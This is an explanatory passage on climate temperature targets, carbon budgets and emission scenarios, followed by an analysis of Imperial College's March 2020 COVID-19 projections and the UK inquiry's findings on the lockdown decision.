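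Britain put the target of net zero by 2050 into law in 2019, and dozens of other countries adopted similar goals. The 2050 target was easier to adopt than the 45 percent cut by 2030 that came with it. If a country holds its emissions steady from 2030 and drops to zero only in 2050, it will emit about twice as much carbon dioxide over those twenty years as it would by cutting emissions in a straight line from the same starting level.

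### Should there be a temperature target at all?

In 2014 the political scientist David Victor and the astrophysicist Charles Kennel argued in *Nature* that governments should abandon the 2 °C goal. UC San Diego's *‘Ditch the 2° C Warming Goal’* summarizes their case. They thought the goal was unattainable and had let politicians "pretend that they are organizing for action" and neglect adaptation. Governments can't control the temperature directly, so a diplomat who agrees to a temperature limit doesn't know what his country has promised to do. Victor and Kennel also noted that surface temperatures had hardly risen since 1998, while the oceans and the Arctic had kept warming. They wanted governments to track several vital signs, including ocean heat and greenhouse gas concentrations.

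Victor and Kennel's point about the pause was weak, and record temperatures in the following years soon refuted it. Rahmstorf replied that natural variation moves the global average temperature by only about 0.1 °C from year to year, and that 1998 was an exceptionally hot year to start from. He also argued that the extreme events they wanted to include in an index vary much more than the temperature does.

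On feasibility, Rahmstorf cited the IPCC's estimate that staying below 2 °C would reduce annual consumption growth by about 0.06 percentage points, for instance from 2 percent to 1.94 percent. After 85 years, people would be about 5 percent poorer than otherwise, before counting the benefits of less warming. But such estimates typically assume that every country takes part and plans with perfect foresight. They show that the limit was affordable, but Victor and Kennel doubted that governments would cooperate, and Rahmstorf conceded that their pessimism might be justified.

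Knutti and colleagues conclude that global temperature is the best quantity to limit, because scientists measure it well and it tracks both total emissions and most kinds of damage. Greenhouse gas concentrations are also easy to measure, but warming would continue for decades after they stopped rising. Sea level responds too slowly. But they say the 2 °C target had failed to bring about the necessary emission cuts. In 2015 they considered the argument over 1.5 or 2 °C irrelevant, writing that "we need to agree how to start, not where to end mitigation", since either limit required much the same decisions at first.

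Defenders of the temperature target compare it to a speed limit. A car at 51 kilometers an hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 50, but drivers need one number everybody knows. Nearly 200 governments with different interests would have trouble agreeing on a weighted index of ice, heat and rainfall. A single limit also lets anyone add up the countries' pledges and see how far short they fall, as the UN climate conference did when it expressed "grave concern" about the gap.

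Knowing the gap doesn't give any one country a reason to close it, and the Paris Agreement has no enforcement body. In laboratory games designed by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, groups usually cooperated to avoid a shared loss when they knew exactly where the danger began, and usually failed when they did not. These results suggest that treating 2 °C as a sharp threshold for danger might help governments cooperate, but only as long as they believe the threshold is real.

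Projected warming has fallen since 2015 but remains above 2 °C. Knutti's team expected 3 to 5 °C of warming by 2100. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme put the figure at about 2.8 °C under current policies, and 2.3 to 2.5 °C if countries fully carried out their pledges. The target may have helped, but solar panels, wind turbines and batteries also became much cheaper, and nobody can say how much of the improvement would have happened without the target.

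### Overshoot and the law

The World Meteorological Organization estimates that 2024 was 1.55 °C warmer than the late nineteenth century, and 2025 about 1.44 °C warmer. Scientists interpret the Paris limit as an average over about two decades, which evens out natural variation, so one year above 1.5 °C does not breach it. A large group of climate scientists estimated in 2025 that human activity had caused 1.36 °C of warming by 2024 and was adding 0.27 °C a decade. At that rate, human-caused warming would reach 1.5 °C around 2029.

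A twenty-year average is a poor trigger for policy because it can confirm that the world has crossed the limit only about ten years afterward. Governments therefore have to rely on projections to judge whether warming has reached the limit. The UN Environment Programme now expects warming to exceed 1.5 °C, very likely within the next decade, so the practical question is by how much and whether the temperature can be lowered again. Lowering it by 0.1 °C would require removing about 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, roughly five years of current emissions, and might not restore ice sheets or species lost in the meantime.

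As Knutti and colleagues noted before the Paris conference, nobody had settled whether a temperature target was a limit the world must never exceed or a level it could exceed and later return to. In July 2025, the International Court of Justice clarified what the target requires of each country, in a unanimous advisory opinion on states' climate duties requested by the UN General Assembly. The Paris Agreement gives 2 °C the stronger wording, but the judges found that its members had made 1.5 °C their primary goal through later decisions. They concluded that each country's pledge must reflect its highest possible ambition and make an adequate contribution to meeting the 1.5 °C goal.

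The opinion is not binding, though national courts can draw on it. It mainly requires countries to make a serious effort, so a country does not break the law merely because the world passes 1.5 °C. The judges also found that customary law requires all states to prevent significant harm to the climate, including those outside the climate treaties. That duty still applies to the United States, which left the Paris Agreement in January 2026.

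## Carbon budgets and emission scenarios

In 2009 climate scientists found that how far the planet warms depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. This gave governments a simple way to get from a temperature limit to decisions such as how many coal plants to keep open. A carbon budget is the total amount of carbon dioxide people can emit while keeping warming below a chosen limit. Germany's highest court used one in striking down part of a climate law. Economists have used carbon budgets to test whether temperature targets were achievable, in scenarios that made some doubtful assumptions about coal, solar power and removing carbon dioxide from the air.

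### Why the total matters

Three teams published versions of the finding in *Nature* within a few weeks. *Warming caused by cumulative carbon emissions towards the trillionth tonne* (Allen et al., 2009) estimated that emitting a trillion tonnes of carbon, or 3.67 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, would most likely cause peak warming of 2 °C, with a range of 1.3 to 3.9 °C. People had already emitted about half of that amount, and the timing of the rest would make little difference to peak warming.

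Matthews, Gillett and colleagues (2009), in *The proportionality of global warming to cumulative carbon emissions*, measured the ratio of warming to emissions. Science 2.0's *What is your yardstick for climate change?* gives their best estimate as 1.5 °C per trillion tonnes of carbon, with a range of 1.0 to 2.1 °C. Malte Meinshausen and his colleagues calculated that emitting 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2000 and 2050 would bring a one in four chance of exceeding 2 °C, and that emitting 1,440 billion tonnes would raise the chance to one in two. Keeping to the smaller total meant leaving more than half of the world's proven oil, gas and coal reserves in the ground until at least 2050, whereas thirty years earlier governments had worried about running out of these fuels.

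The proportionality between cumulative emissions and warming is partly a coincidence. Each extra tonne of carbon dioxide in the air traps a little less heat than the one before, but oceans and forests also absorb a smaller share of each tonne emitted, and the two effects roughly cancel. After emissions stop, the oceans keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which cools the planet, while the slow warming of the deep ocean pushes surface temperatures up, so the net effect is close to zero.

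### Working out the budget

The IPCC calculates how much warming is left before the limit and divides it by the warming each tonne causes. With all the adjustments, the remaining budget is

B = (L − W − N − Z)/k − F − E.

L is the temperature limit and W is the warming people have already caused. N is the further warming expected from everything other than carbon dioxide, such as methane, and Z is any warming that occurs after carbon dioxide emissions reach zero. Dividing by k, the warming per tonne of carbon dioxide, converts degrees into tonnes. F allows for thawing permafrost and similar feedbacks, and E is the carbon dioxide people have emitted since the date to which W applies.

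The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* estimates that human-caused warming averaged 1.07 °C in 2010 to 2019, which leaves 0.43 °C before warming reaches 1.5 °C. The IPCC's published budget implies that about 0.1 °C of this will come from sources other than carbon dioxide, and it assumes no further warming after carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero. Carbon dioxide can therefore cause another 0.33 °C. At the IPCC's best estimate of 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, that allows about 730 billion tonnes. But the 1.07 °C is an average for a decade centered on the start of 2015, and people emitted about 200 billion tonnes over the next five years. Subtracting those emissions and another 11 billion tonnes for feedbacks leaves about 520 billion tonnes from the start of 2020, close to the 500 billion that the IPCC published.

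The table changes one input at a time. Budgets are in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020.

| Input | Value used | Budget with a lower value | Budget with a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming so far | 1.07 °C | 740 (at 0.97) | 300 (at 1.17) |
| Future warming from other pollutants | 0.10 °C | 740 (at 0) | 300 (at 0.20) |
| Warming after emissions reach zero | 0 °C | 740 (at –0.1) | 300 (at 0.1) |
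| Warming per 1,000 billion tonnes | 0.45 °C | 1,010 (at 0.27) | 310 (at 0.63) |
| Feedbacks, billion tonnes per degree | 26 | 560 (at –71) | 480 (at 123) |

An error of a tenth of a degree in any of the first three rows changes the budget by about 220 billion tonnes. The 1.5 °C budget is sensitive to such errors because it is a small difference between larger numbers. The IPCC's budget for an even chance of staying below 2 °C was 1,350 billion tonnes, so the same error would change it by a much smaller percentage.

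Rogelj (2021), in *A deep dive into the IPCC’s updated carbon budget numbers*, points out that the acceptable chance of exceeding the temperature limit is a value judgment, as is the limit itself. The budget of 500 billion tonnes gave only an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C. For a two-in-three chance, the budget was 400 billion tonnes. Rogelj suggests that the even odds can also be read as a one-in-two chance that governments will have to tighten their policies later.

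### From 500 billion tonnes to 130 billion

A large group of climate scientists updates the carbon budget every year. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, from the start of 2026, people could emit 130 billion tonnes of CO2 and still have an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5 °C. Average warming over the latest decade was 1.24 °C, and the estimate allows 0.10 °C for other pollutants. The remaining 0.16 °C corresponds to about 360 billion tonnes, most of which people had already emitted by the end of 2025.

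The budget has therefore fallen by 370 billion tonnes since the IPCC's estimate for 2020. About two-thirds of that, 250 billion tonnes, is carbon dioxide that people emitted in the meantime. The rest comes from revisions to the science. The largest revision, about 100 billion tonnes, concerns aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air that reflect sunlight. As countries burn less coal and oil, the air gets cleaner, and newer models project more warming from this than the IPCC had assumed. Higher recent temperatures reduced the budget by a few tens of billions more, and a newer set of scenarios by about 10 billion.

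Earlier revisions had increased the budget. According to Rogelj, the IPCC's 2021 budget was about 300 billion tonnes larger than its 2013 one, after adjusting for emissions in between, because researchers had found a way to keep models' errors about past warming from carrying over into projections of future warming.

At current emissions of 42 billion tonnes a year, 130 billion tonnes would last a little over three years. Forster and colleagues' figure assumes that methane emissions fall by about half between 2020 and 2050. Depending on how far countries cut methane and other pollutants, the budget could be about 200 billion tonnes higher or lower, more than the entire remaining budget. A budget of 300 billion tonnes would still require very fast cuts, so the uncertainty makes little difference to what governments should do first, though it matters much more to anyone who treats the budget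 as an amount they are allowed to emit.

### Budgets in law

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 requires the government to cap national emissions for each five-year period, and to set the cap twelve years before the period begins. The independent Climate Change Committee advises on the level. The caps are set this early because investors need to know the rules before they build power lines or factories.

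The latest cap, the seventh, covers 2038 to 2042. According to the UK government's *Carbon budgets*, it is 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, with other greenhouse gases counted by their warming effect. That is about 87 percent below the 1990 level. The sixth cap, for 2033 to 2037, is 965 million tonnes. The energy secretary, Miliband (2026), laid the draft order for the seventh before Parliament on June 2, citing the Middle East crisis and its effect on energy markets as well as the net zero target. CIBSE Journal's *MPs approve new target to cut carbon by 87% by 2042* reports that the House of Commons approved it by 238 votes to 94 on June 24, six days before the legal deadline.

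These caps have legal force, though mainly over procedure. In 2022 and 2024, the High Court ruled that the government's plans for meeting them were unlawful, partly because ministers lacked enough information about whether the plans would work.

Scientists can use physics to estimate how much the world can emit, but not how much of that belongs to Britain, so a British carbon budget is a different kind of number from the global one. In 2008 the committee used a rule of roughly equal emissions per person by 2050, which for Britain meant a cut of about 80 percent. It now starts from the legal target of net zero by 2050 and works out a feasible route, which Climate Change Laws of the World's *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026) calls the "Balanced Pathway".

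The feasible route exceeds an equal share of the 1.5 °C budget. Britain has about 0.85 percent of the world's people, so its equal share of 130 billion tonnes would be about 1.1 billion. The sixth and seventh caps together allow 1.5 billion tonnes, and they don't begin until 2033. Some of that is gases other than carbon dioxide, but not enough to account for the difference.

The rule for dividing the carbon budget matters even more for other countries. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population and produces about 12 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. If governments divided the 130 billion tonnes equally per person, the United States would use up its share in about a year and India in about seven. If they divided it in proportion to current emissions, every country's share would last about three years. A rule that counted past emissions would leave the United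 States with no remaining share.

In March 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered a challenge by young people and others to the country's 2019 climate law, which set targets only up to 2030. The government's environmental advisory council had started from an IPCC budget for a two-in-three chance of staying below 1.75 °C and calculated Germany's share by population as 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020. The law would have let the country emit nearly all of that amount by 2030.

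The judges did not hold the government to that figure, because the calculation was uncertain and depended on value judgments. They also rejected the claim that the law already violated the state's duty to protect people from climate change. But they ruled that parliament could not leave so much of the burden until after 2030 without planning for it, because the cuts needed then might severely restrict younger people's freedom. Within months parliament moved the climate neutrality date from 2050 to 2045 and raised the 2030 target from a 55 percent cut to 65 percent.

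A different sharing rule would have weakened the case as much as a different climate estimate would have. If the council had shared out the budget in proportion to current emissions, Germany would have had roughly 10 billion tonnes, with about a third left in 2030. The court might still have objected to the lack of targets, but it would have had less reason to expect such hardship after 2030.

### Overspending now and removing it later

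Economists use integrated assessment models, which combine the energy system, land use and a simple climate model, to look for the cheapest way to stay within a temperature limit. The IPCC's 2014 report drew on scenarios from these models. Of the 116 that were likely to keep warming below 2 °C, 101 relied on removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air in the second half of the century. The usual method, which hardly anyone was using when the scenarios came out, was to grow trees or crops, burn them in power stations, capture the carbon dioxide and bury it.

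The models' scenarios relied on removal because of the 2009 finding combined with a discount rate. If only total net emissions matter, a tonne emitted now and removed in 45 years causes about the same final warming as a tonne never emitted. Suppose removal will then cost $200 a tonne. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that is equivalent to about $22 today, so the scenario postpones any emission cut that costs more than $22 a tonne. At 2 percent, the figure would be about $82, and the scenario would include much larger cuts now.

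In *The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (2016), Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters called reliance on carbon removal an unjust and high-stakes gamble. The bioenergy crops might need an area at least as large as India, in competition with food and wildlife. If removal failed to work on that scale, the carbon dioxide would already be in the air, and people who had no part in the decision would live with the warming. In *The Politics of Anticipation* (2018), the social scientists Silke Beck and Martin Mahony argued that the IPCC had helped make a speculative technology look like a normal part of climate policy by including removal in so many of its pathways. In their view, scenarios influence which futures governments take seriously, so modelers cannot claim to be neutral.

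Modelers replied that their scenarios describe what would follow from stated assumptions and are not recommendations. Governments had asked how to meet a strict target after decades of delay, and most of the scenarios that met it included carbon removal. Modelers also looked for alternatives. In 2018 a team led by the Dutch modeler Detlef van Vuuren found that eating less meat, using energy more efficiently and switching to electricity faster could greatly reduce the need for removal, but in most cases would not eliminate it.

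The reply describes the models fairly, but it does not answer Beck and Mahony. A minister who learned that 2 °C was still achievable at moderate cost seldom learned that this depended on a carbon removal industry that did not exist. Without removal, some models could not have met the target, and others would have shown much higher costs. Governments might then have cut emissions faster, as the critics assume, or they might have given up on 2 °C. There is no good evidence either way.

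Removing a tonne of CO2 may not fully offset emitting one. The IPCC notes that removing a tonne may lower atmospheric CO2 by up to 10 percent less than emitting a tonne raises it, because oceans and land release some of the carbon they had absorbed.

*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes seven new scenarios that climate modelers will run for the next IPCC report. The economists who built them had to limit how fast carbon dioxide removal can grow. Even so, in the lowest-emission scenario, people would remove a net 10 to 20 billion tonnes a year by 2100, up to about half of what they emit now.

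### The coal-heavy future

RCP8.5, the best-known high-emission scenario, is named for the 8.5 watts per square meter of forcing it reaches in 2100. Its designers assumed a large population, slow technical progress and a roughly fivefold increase in coal use. They meant it to represent the upper end of possible outcomes without climate policy, and only about a tenth of comparable scenarios in the literature went higher.

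Many researchers and journalists called RCP8.5, a worst-case emission scenario, "business as usual". Readers of the CIA's 1977 oil report had also mistaken a worst case for a forecast. Using RCP8.5 as the baseline also exaggerates how much warming climate policy can prevent. The IPCC's best estimate for SSP5-8.5, the updated version of the scenario, is about 4.4 °C of warming by the end of the century, while the UN estimates about 2.8 °C under current policies. Holding warming to 2 °C would therefore prevent about 2.4 °C relative to SSP5-8.5, but about 0.8 °C relative to current policies.

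RCP8.5 has legitimate uses. Its high greenhouse gas concentrations make the climate's response easier to distinguish from natural variation, and an engineer designing a flood barrier should know what a very bad outcome looks like. In 2020 Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues also defended it because total emissions since 2005 had matched it closely. That is true, but the scenarios differed little over those years. RCP8.5 differs from the others in its assumptions about coal use after the middle of the century.

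Van Vuuren and colleagues now judge emissions that high to be implausible, because of cheaper renewable energy, the spread of climate policy and recent emission trends. Their replacement scenario, called High, assumes that governments roll back existing policies, and its emissions in 2100 are about a third above today's. They expect the seven scenarios to produce about 1.5 to almost 3.5 °C of warming by 2100. *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the modelers' association IAMC, says that warming could still exceed 4 °C if the climate proves more sensitive than expected, and that the lowest scenario no longer stays below 1.5 °C throughout. Pielke, a longtime critic of RCP8.5, notes that High is meant for exploring risks, whereas SSP5-8.5 served as a reference case.

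The old scenarios stayed in use for so long partly because new ones take years to prepare and run. Economists began preparing the previous set in 2015, and climate modelers finished running it in 2020. Studies of floods and harvests could start only then, so the schedule itself caused assumption drag by making them rely on energy assumptions that were already five years old.

The new scenarios still come without probabilities. Van Vuuren and colleagues say that estimating them requires judgments that researchers disagree on, and they admit that "plausibility is a subjective judgment" too. Their caution is understandable, but a town deciding how high to build a sea wall can't apply the cost-loss rule without a probability. If scientists don't supply one, the town's consultants will, which is how people came to treat a worst-case scenario as business as usual.

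### Solar power

One scenario overestimated coal, and nearly all underestimated solar power. In *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition*, Rupert Way and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections from integrated assessment models of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected declines averaged 2.6 percent a year and were all below 6 percent, but the cost actually fell by 15 percent a year.

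| Yearly fall in cost | Total fall over ten years |
|---|---|
| 2.6% (average projection) | 23% |
| 6% (above every projection) | 46% |
| 15% (actual) | 80% |

Projections of how much solar capacity the world would build were also too low. For years the main scenario of the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, showed yearly installations staying roughly level, but they kept climbing. The agency pointed out that this scenario assumed no new policies and was not a forecast, but readers often used it as one.

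Some of the errors came from limits that modelers imposed by hand. They set a minimum cost for solar or a maximum growth rate, and the industry repeatedly passed both. These errors also made the other assumptions look more reasonable, because if solar stays expensive, coal has fewer competitors and removing carbon dioxide later is cheaper than avoiding emissions now.

Way and his colleagues instead used Wright's law, which holds that a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. At 20 percent per doubling, a common estimate for solar panels, four doublings make them 59 percent cheaper. Solar capacity doubled a little over four times between 2010 and 2020, so the law would also have underestimated the actual fall in cost, but by much less than the models did. The team tested the method on more than 50 technologies and used its errors to attach probabilities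 to new forecasts. They concluded that replacing fossil fuels quickly would probably save trillions of dollars compared with keeping them, even before counting the damage from climate change.

This is still extrapolation, the method that misled the electric utilities before 1973. Unlike the utilities' version, it ties the trend to a cause, experience in manufacturing, and the team checked how often it had failed. But some technologies do not follow the pattern. Nuclear plants became more expensive in several countries as companies built more of them. Cheap panels also don't guarantee a cheap electricity system, because the system needs power lines and storage as well.

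The cost of solar power fell partly because some governments bought it when it was expensive. Germany began paying generous fixed prices for it in 2000 and installed more than a third of the world's new panels in 2010. Chinese manufacturers built factories to meet the demand. If governments had believed the forecasts and waited for solar to become cheap, those factories would have had few customers, and the forecasts would have been more accurate.

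## The March 2020 COVID-19 projections and the decision to lock down

On March 16, 2020, epidemiologists at Imperial College London published a projection that COVID-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything about it. A week later the British government ordered people to stay at home. Ministers had received much the same warning before the projection was published, although many people concluded that it had caused the lockdown. Ministers lacked a good estimate of how many people had the virus and how fast that number was growing.

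### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows only while R is above 1. R0 is the value of R at the start of an epidemic, when nobody is immune or has changed their behavior.

R0 largely determines how fast an epidemic grows. If people pass on the virus an average of T days after catching it, infections double roughly every

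T × ln 2 / ln R0

days. The Imperial team assumed an R0 of 2.4 and a T of 6.5 days, which gives a doubling time of about five days. With an R0 of 3.5, the doubling time is under four days.

R0 also affects how many people eventually catch the virus. As people recover and become immune, each infected person meets fewer people who can still catch it, so R falls. With an R0 of 2.4, R reaches 1 when 58 percent of the population has been infected. The epidemic continues past that point because many people are still infectious and go on to infect others.

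Reducing contact between people lowers R too. If R falls in proportion to contacts, people must cut their contacts by 58 percent to bring R down to 1 when R0 is 2.4, and by 71 percent when R0 is 3.5.

### Report 9

In *Report 9*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) adapted a computer model that Neil Ferguson and others had developed to plan for pandemic flu. This individual-based model simulated each person separately. It created a population from census data and assigned people to households, schools and workplaces. Infected people could pass the virus to others in those places or in the wider community. An infected person's chances of needing a hospital bed and of dying depended on age.

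The team simulated a policy by changing how often people in the model met. When everyone practiced social distancing, for example, it assumed contacts would fall by 25 percent at work and 75 percent in the wider community, but rise by 25 percent at home. It also assumed half of households would comply with a quarantine request. Nobody had tried these policies in Britain, so the figures were informed guesses.

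The team estimated R0 from the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, and estimated from Chinese cases that 0.9 percent of infected people would die, with a range of 0.4 to 1.4 percent. The model projected that, with no response, 81 percent of the population would catch the virus. Applying these percentages to Great Britain's population of about 65 million gives about 474,000 deaths, close to the model's projection of 510,000, the most famous number in the report. The detailed model was more useful for comparing policies than for producing this figure.

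The table gives the results for Great Britain with an R0 of 2.4. In the last two rows, social distancing and any school closures begin whenever intensive care units diagnose more than 100 new cases in a week, and stop when the weekly number falls to 25.

| Policy | Deaths | Peak demand for intensive care beds |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 510,000 | over 30 times capacity |
| Three months of isolating cases and quarantining households, with distancing for people over 70 | about 250,000 | at least 8 times capacity |
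| Isolating cases, quarantining households and distancing for everyone, on and off for two years | 87,000 | about twice capacity |
| The same, with schools and universities closed | 13,000 | about a third of capacity |

The team called the second policy mitigation because it slowed the epidemic without trying to stop it. The last two were suppression policies, which aim to push R below 1. In the United States, mitigation would also roughly halve deaths, to between 1.1 and 1.2 million, and leave hospitals just as overwhelmed.

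The team didn't consider the economic or ethical consequences of either strategy, yet it concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time". That conclusion depended on a judgment that a government could not let its hospitals be overwhelmed. Most people would probably agree, but the model could not establish it. The team also said plainly that no one could be sure suppression would work, since people would have to keep it up for perhaps 18 months until a vaccine arrived.

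### Why the death toll is no test

Report 9 projected 510,000 deaths in an epidemic in which neither the government nor the public reacted, a scenario Ferguson and colleagues called unlikely. Critics of the report point out that about 227,000 people in the UK had died of COVID-19 by 2023, less than half the projected number. But those deaths occurred over three years, and a vaccine was available for more than two of them.

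Defenders of lockdown overstate its effect when they credit it with the entire difference between projected and actual deaths. President Donald Trump did much the same when he cited the projection of 2.2 million US deaths to claim that his policies had saved millions of lives. The projection may have helped prevent some of the deaths it forecast by prompting lockdowns, but people would have avoided one another to some extent without any orders.

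Britain attempted something close to suppression, so it makes more sense to compare the actual deaths with the projections for that strategy, which were too low. With all four measures in place and an R0 of 2.4, the model projected between 8,700 and 39,000 deaths over two years, depending on how early the measures began. More than 40,000 people had died by the summer of 2020.

### Two retrospective tests

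The physicist Graeme Ackland and three colleagues at Edinburgh reran the model using code that Imperial later released. They reported in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (Rice, Wynne and colleagues, 2020) that the model would have forecast deaths well if the Imperial team had used an R0 of about 3.5 and an earlier start to the epidemic than Report 9 assumed. The paper's detailed results favor an R0 between 3.0 and 3.5.

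Ackland later said that, with hindsight, the model was "remarkably accurate," according to Imperial College London's *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections*. Much of that accuracy depended on hindsight, because the Edinburgh team set every simulation to reach about 15,600 deaths by April 9 and then looked for the R0 that best matched the rest of the curve. They acknowledged that changing other inputs might have fit the data as well. Their result shows that the model could describe the epidemic, but ministers in March had only the version with the wrong R0.

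The error affected timing far more than it affected the projected deaths with no response. Raising R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 increased those deaths only from 410,000 to 550,000, because most people catch the virus in either case. But infections that double every five days grow sevenfold in two weeks, while they grow 25-fold if they double every three days, as Rice and colleagues think they may have done in early March. Hospital cases lag two to three weeks behind a change in policy, so a government that waited for intensive care units to fill would act far too late.

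In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) studied how uncertainty in the model's inputs affected its projections. They counted 940 inputs, many of which had no effect on a COVID-19 simulation. They varied the 19 they found mattered most within plausible ranges and ran the model 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios. The inputs had a standard deviation of about 20 percent of their mean, on average. For projected deaths, the standard deviation was 61 percent of the mean in one scenario and 39 percent in the other, so the model had magnified the uncertainty two- to threefold.

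Report 9 had projected 8,700 deaths in the first scenario. The new runs averaged almost double that, and a few were five or six times as high. Three inputs accounted for about half of the variation: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before sick people isolated themselves. Some magnification of error is unavoidable because a small error in a growth rate compounds. But a government given only the single figure could not see how much worse the outcome might be under the same policy.

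The actual death count fell outside even this wider range, mainly because the simulated epidemic started too slowly. Edeling and colleagues had kept R0 and the triggers fixed within each scenario, so their range omitted some uncertainty. They also noted that Ferguson's team had never claimed it could match the death count in the coming months.

Critics also attacked the quality of the computer code. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* reports that Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge researcher, ran the released code and reproduced the report's results. This answers the charge that the program gave arbitrary answers, but it doesn't show that the model's assumptions were correct.

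In Report 9, adding school and university closures to the mitigation policy raised projected deaths from about 260,000 to about 360,000, even though the same closures greatly reduced deaths under suppression. The mitigation policy ended after three months, with no vaccine. Closing schools kept young people from catching the virus and becoming immune in that time, so a larger second wave reached older people after the restrictions ended. According to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reanalysis of model used for Imperial Report 9*, the Edinburgh epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse considered this scenario probably unrealistic. A government would be unlikely to lift every restriction on schedule while cases were rising. Still, the example shows that a restriction's value can depend on what the government plans to do afterward.

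### What ministers knew, and when

Heather Hallett, a retired judge, leads the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic. Her *Module 2 Report*, published in November 2025, covers how the governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland made their main decisions. It concludes that all four knew of a reasonable worst case in which up to 80 percent of the population would catch the virus, almost the same share as in Report 9, and a great many would die. Hallett calls February 2020 "a lost month" because scientists already knew that the virus had spread beyond China and was causing far more serious illness there than official figures showed. Officials had wrongly assured ministers that the country was well prepared.

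The worst-case projection did not make clear when the worst case might begin. Britain was testing too few people to notice that the virus was spreading widely. According to BBC News, the inquiry found that containment, the attempt to trace and isolate every case, had failed by March 12, but that scientists didn't advise abandoning it because they didn't know how far the virus had spread. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, also preferred to wait until the World Health Organization had accepted that there was a pandemic. The inquiry judged this wrong.

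The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* says it was clear by March 13 that there were several times as many cases as previously estimated, and that merely slowing the virus would risk overwhelming hospitals. On March 16 the government asked people with symptoms to isolate, their households to quarantine and everyone to avoid unnecessary contact. It made staying at home compulsory on March 23.

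The Imperial team published Report 9 on the day of the first of these announcements, too late for its publication to have produced the advice. But the modelers had been sharing results with the government for weeks, so their work had more influence than the date suggests. The London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine also had its own models, and Italian hospitals were already full. Report 9 attributes the case against mitigation to evidence from the preceding few days. Doctors in Italy and Britain had found that patients needed about twice as much intensive care as planners had assumed, and the National Health Service had become more certain of how many beds it could add.

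Without Report 9, Britain would therefore probably still have locked down in late March. Better estimates of R0 and current infections in the first week of March might have brought the decision forward, because the scientists' advice depended on how far they thought the epidemic had progressed. Lowering the projected deaths from 510,000 to 300,000 would have made little difference, because ministers would have found either number intolerable.

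The government also failed to tell its advisers clearly what it wanted to achieve. Hallett found that the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) gave good advice very quickly, but that this failure limited the advice's usefulness. Rice and colleagues found that, in the model, protecting intensive care units, minimizing deaths and minimizing infections each required a different policy. Scientists who haven't been told which goal comes first have to guess or choose for the government. Ministers then claimed to be "following the science", which gave the public the impression that SAGE had made the decision, and some SAGE members received threats.

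Ministers knew even less about the harm a lockdown would do. Hallett found that none of the four governments had seriously examined its effects on jobs, schooling or vulnerable people. In terms of the cost-loss rule, they had an estimate of the loss but almost no estimate of the cost of protection. Lockdown interrupted children's education, delayed diagnoses of other diseases and harmed many people's mental health. The governments also had no plan for ending the lockdown, although Report 9 had tested triggers for lifting restrictions as well as imposing them.

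Hallett nevertheless rejected the argument that the governments were wrong to lock down on March 23. She concluded that they had no acceptable alternative by then, but only because they had acted so late. She thought the advice of March 16 might conceivably have made a compulsory lockdown unnecessary if it had come sooner.

### The 23,000 deaths

The inquiry's most widely reported finding was that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England by 48 percent, or about 23,000, in the wave that ended on July 1, 2020. Hallett herself was a little cautious, writing that delay "may have cost lives" and that "the evidence suggests" deaths would have fallen by that much. The inquiry's summary used the firmer phrase "modelling shows".

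The figure comes from a study that Edward Knock, Ferguson and other Imperial researchers published in 2021. They used a different model from the one in Report 9, dividing the population of each English region into groups by age and stage of infection. They then adjusted the rate of transmission over time until the model matched records of deaths, hospital patients and test results. When they moved the lockdown a week earlier in the model, deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600. Their range for the second figure was 15,900 to 38,400, so the earlier lockdown could have saved between about 10,000 and 33,000 lives.

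The result depends heavily on how infections changed between March 16 and March 23, after the government issued its advice but before it ordered a lockdown. The table uses a simplified model in which infections doubled every three days until March 16 and halved every two weeks after lockdown. It shows how much an order on March 16 would have reduced a wave that killed 48,000 people.

| Daily infections between March 16 and 23 | Reduction from locking down on March 16 | Deaths avoided |
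|---|---|---|
| Kept doubling every three days | 80% | about 38,000 |
| Rose by two-thirds over the week | 48% | about 23,000 |
| Stayed level | 22% | about 11,000 |
| Fell as fast as they did after lockdown | 0% | 0 |

On these assumptions, a 48 percent reduction means that growth had already slowed a great deal before the order, so the inquiry's estimate accounts for changes in public behavior before March 23. But if growth had slowed even more than the modelers thought, an earlier order would have achieved less.

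Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics, argue in *When the Curve Turned — and the Silence Began* that infection rates were falling before lockdown came into force. They also accuse the inquiry of presenting speculative modeling as settled fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. If they are right about the timing, the estimate credits the legal order with changes that people had made voluntarily or on the government's advice.

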